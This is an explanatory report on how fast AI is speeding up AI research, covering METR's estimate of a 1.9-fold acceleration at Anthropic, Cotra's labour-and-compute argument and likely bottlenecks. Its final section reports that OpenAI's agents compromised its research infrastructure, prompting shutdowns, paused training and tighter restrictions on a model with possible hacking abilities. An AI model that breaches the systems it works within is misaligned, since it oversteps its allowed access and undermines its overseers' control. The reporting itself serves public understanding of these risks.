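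How quickly AI acquires judgement affects how quickly AI improves, because companies need judgement to decide which experiments to run. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of its agents' output. Its researchers still set priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose when to train a larger model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. A finding of fast progress might have pleased investors, who could buy Anthropic's shares two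 weeks after the report came out, but it also alarmed people who want AI to slow down.

The public evidence is mainly the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

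Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. That reading is much harder to defend for someone who also counts unreleased models. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 15% to 30% this year. The finding of an acceleration is more convincing because it surprised people who follow the field closely.

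METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that means it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the reasons for that guess, because Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. But outsiders most need to know how much of the speed-up comes from AI and what might stop it, and the redacted evidence covers both. Publishing it wouldn't settle everything, since METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put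 it together.

Anthropic has promised to treat a large speed-up in AI progress as a warning sign. Its safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

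### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

Capability grows through more computing power for training and through better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while computing power still adds one, better methods have to add three units, triple what they added before. If methods had contributed two thirds of the old pace, they would need to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

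Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so good ones become harder to find sooner. Cotra therefore estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that labour would need to increase perhaps tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

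Cotra notes that this is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the framing and questions had problems, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

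Anthropic reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implied a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents alone. That doesn't rule out a tenfold speed-up, but the minimum it supports is far lower.

OpenAI's data also suggest that a tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve. Suppose that planning, supervising and interpreting results took a fifth of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI doesn't shorten them. Even if agents did everything else instantly, the researcher could work at most five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up originally took no more than a tenth of the researcher's time. Anthropic's researchers may have found ways to use AI for judgement that OpenAI's haven't, but METR's and Anthropic's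 own tests suggest that models are still weak there. Alternatively, computing power may have caused more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or Cotra's formula may overestimate the labour required.

### What could slow AI research down

Cotra's argument implies that if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to speed researchers up by more and more just to sustain a doubled pace of progress. If AI's help stopped growing, progress would slow, even though every researcher would still be far more productive than in 2024.

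AI's help could also keep growing, because faster progress produces better models, which speed up research further. Cotra calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. One year of data from one company is not enough to show whether the acceleration will compound.

Computing power is the most obvious limit. *The view inside OpenAI* calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. An agent can propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but someone still has to find the chips to run them, and agents use chips too. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

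The severity of this limit depends on how well labour can make up for missing computing power. Cotra's formula assumes it can do so fairly well, so a company can keep doubling its research speed on the same chips by quadrupling its labour each time. If labour and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other as AI and human effort were in Demirer and colleagues' study of software releases, even unlimited labour would speed research up by only about 26%. Nobody has shown that AI research resembles shipping software in this way. But if it came close, AI labour alone couldn't have doubled the pace at Anthropic, and growth in computing power would have to explain most of the increase.

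According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. A company that is adding chips quickly also may not notice a shortage until its supply grows more slowly. The best sign of a coming slowdown would be shrinking yearly capability gains at a company whose agents do more and more of the work.

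Security problems have already held back some research. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. More capable agents may need tighter controls, which slow research.

On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by another 59% in a week. About 85% of that computing power went to other models, so total use hardly changed. Restricting one model can greatly slow work on it, but the chips are soon used for other work.
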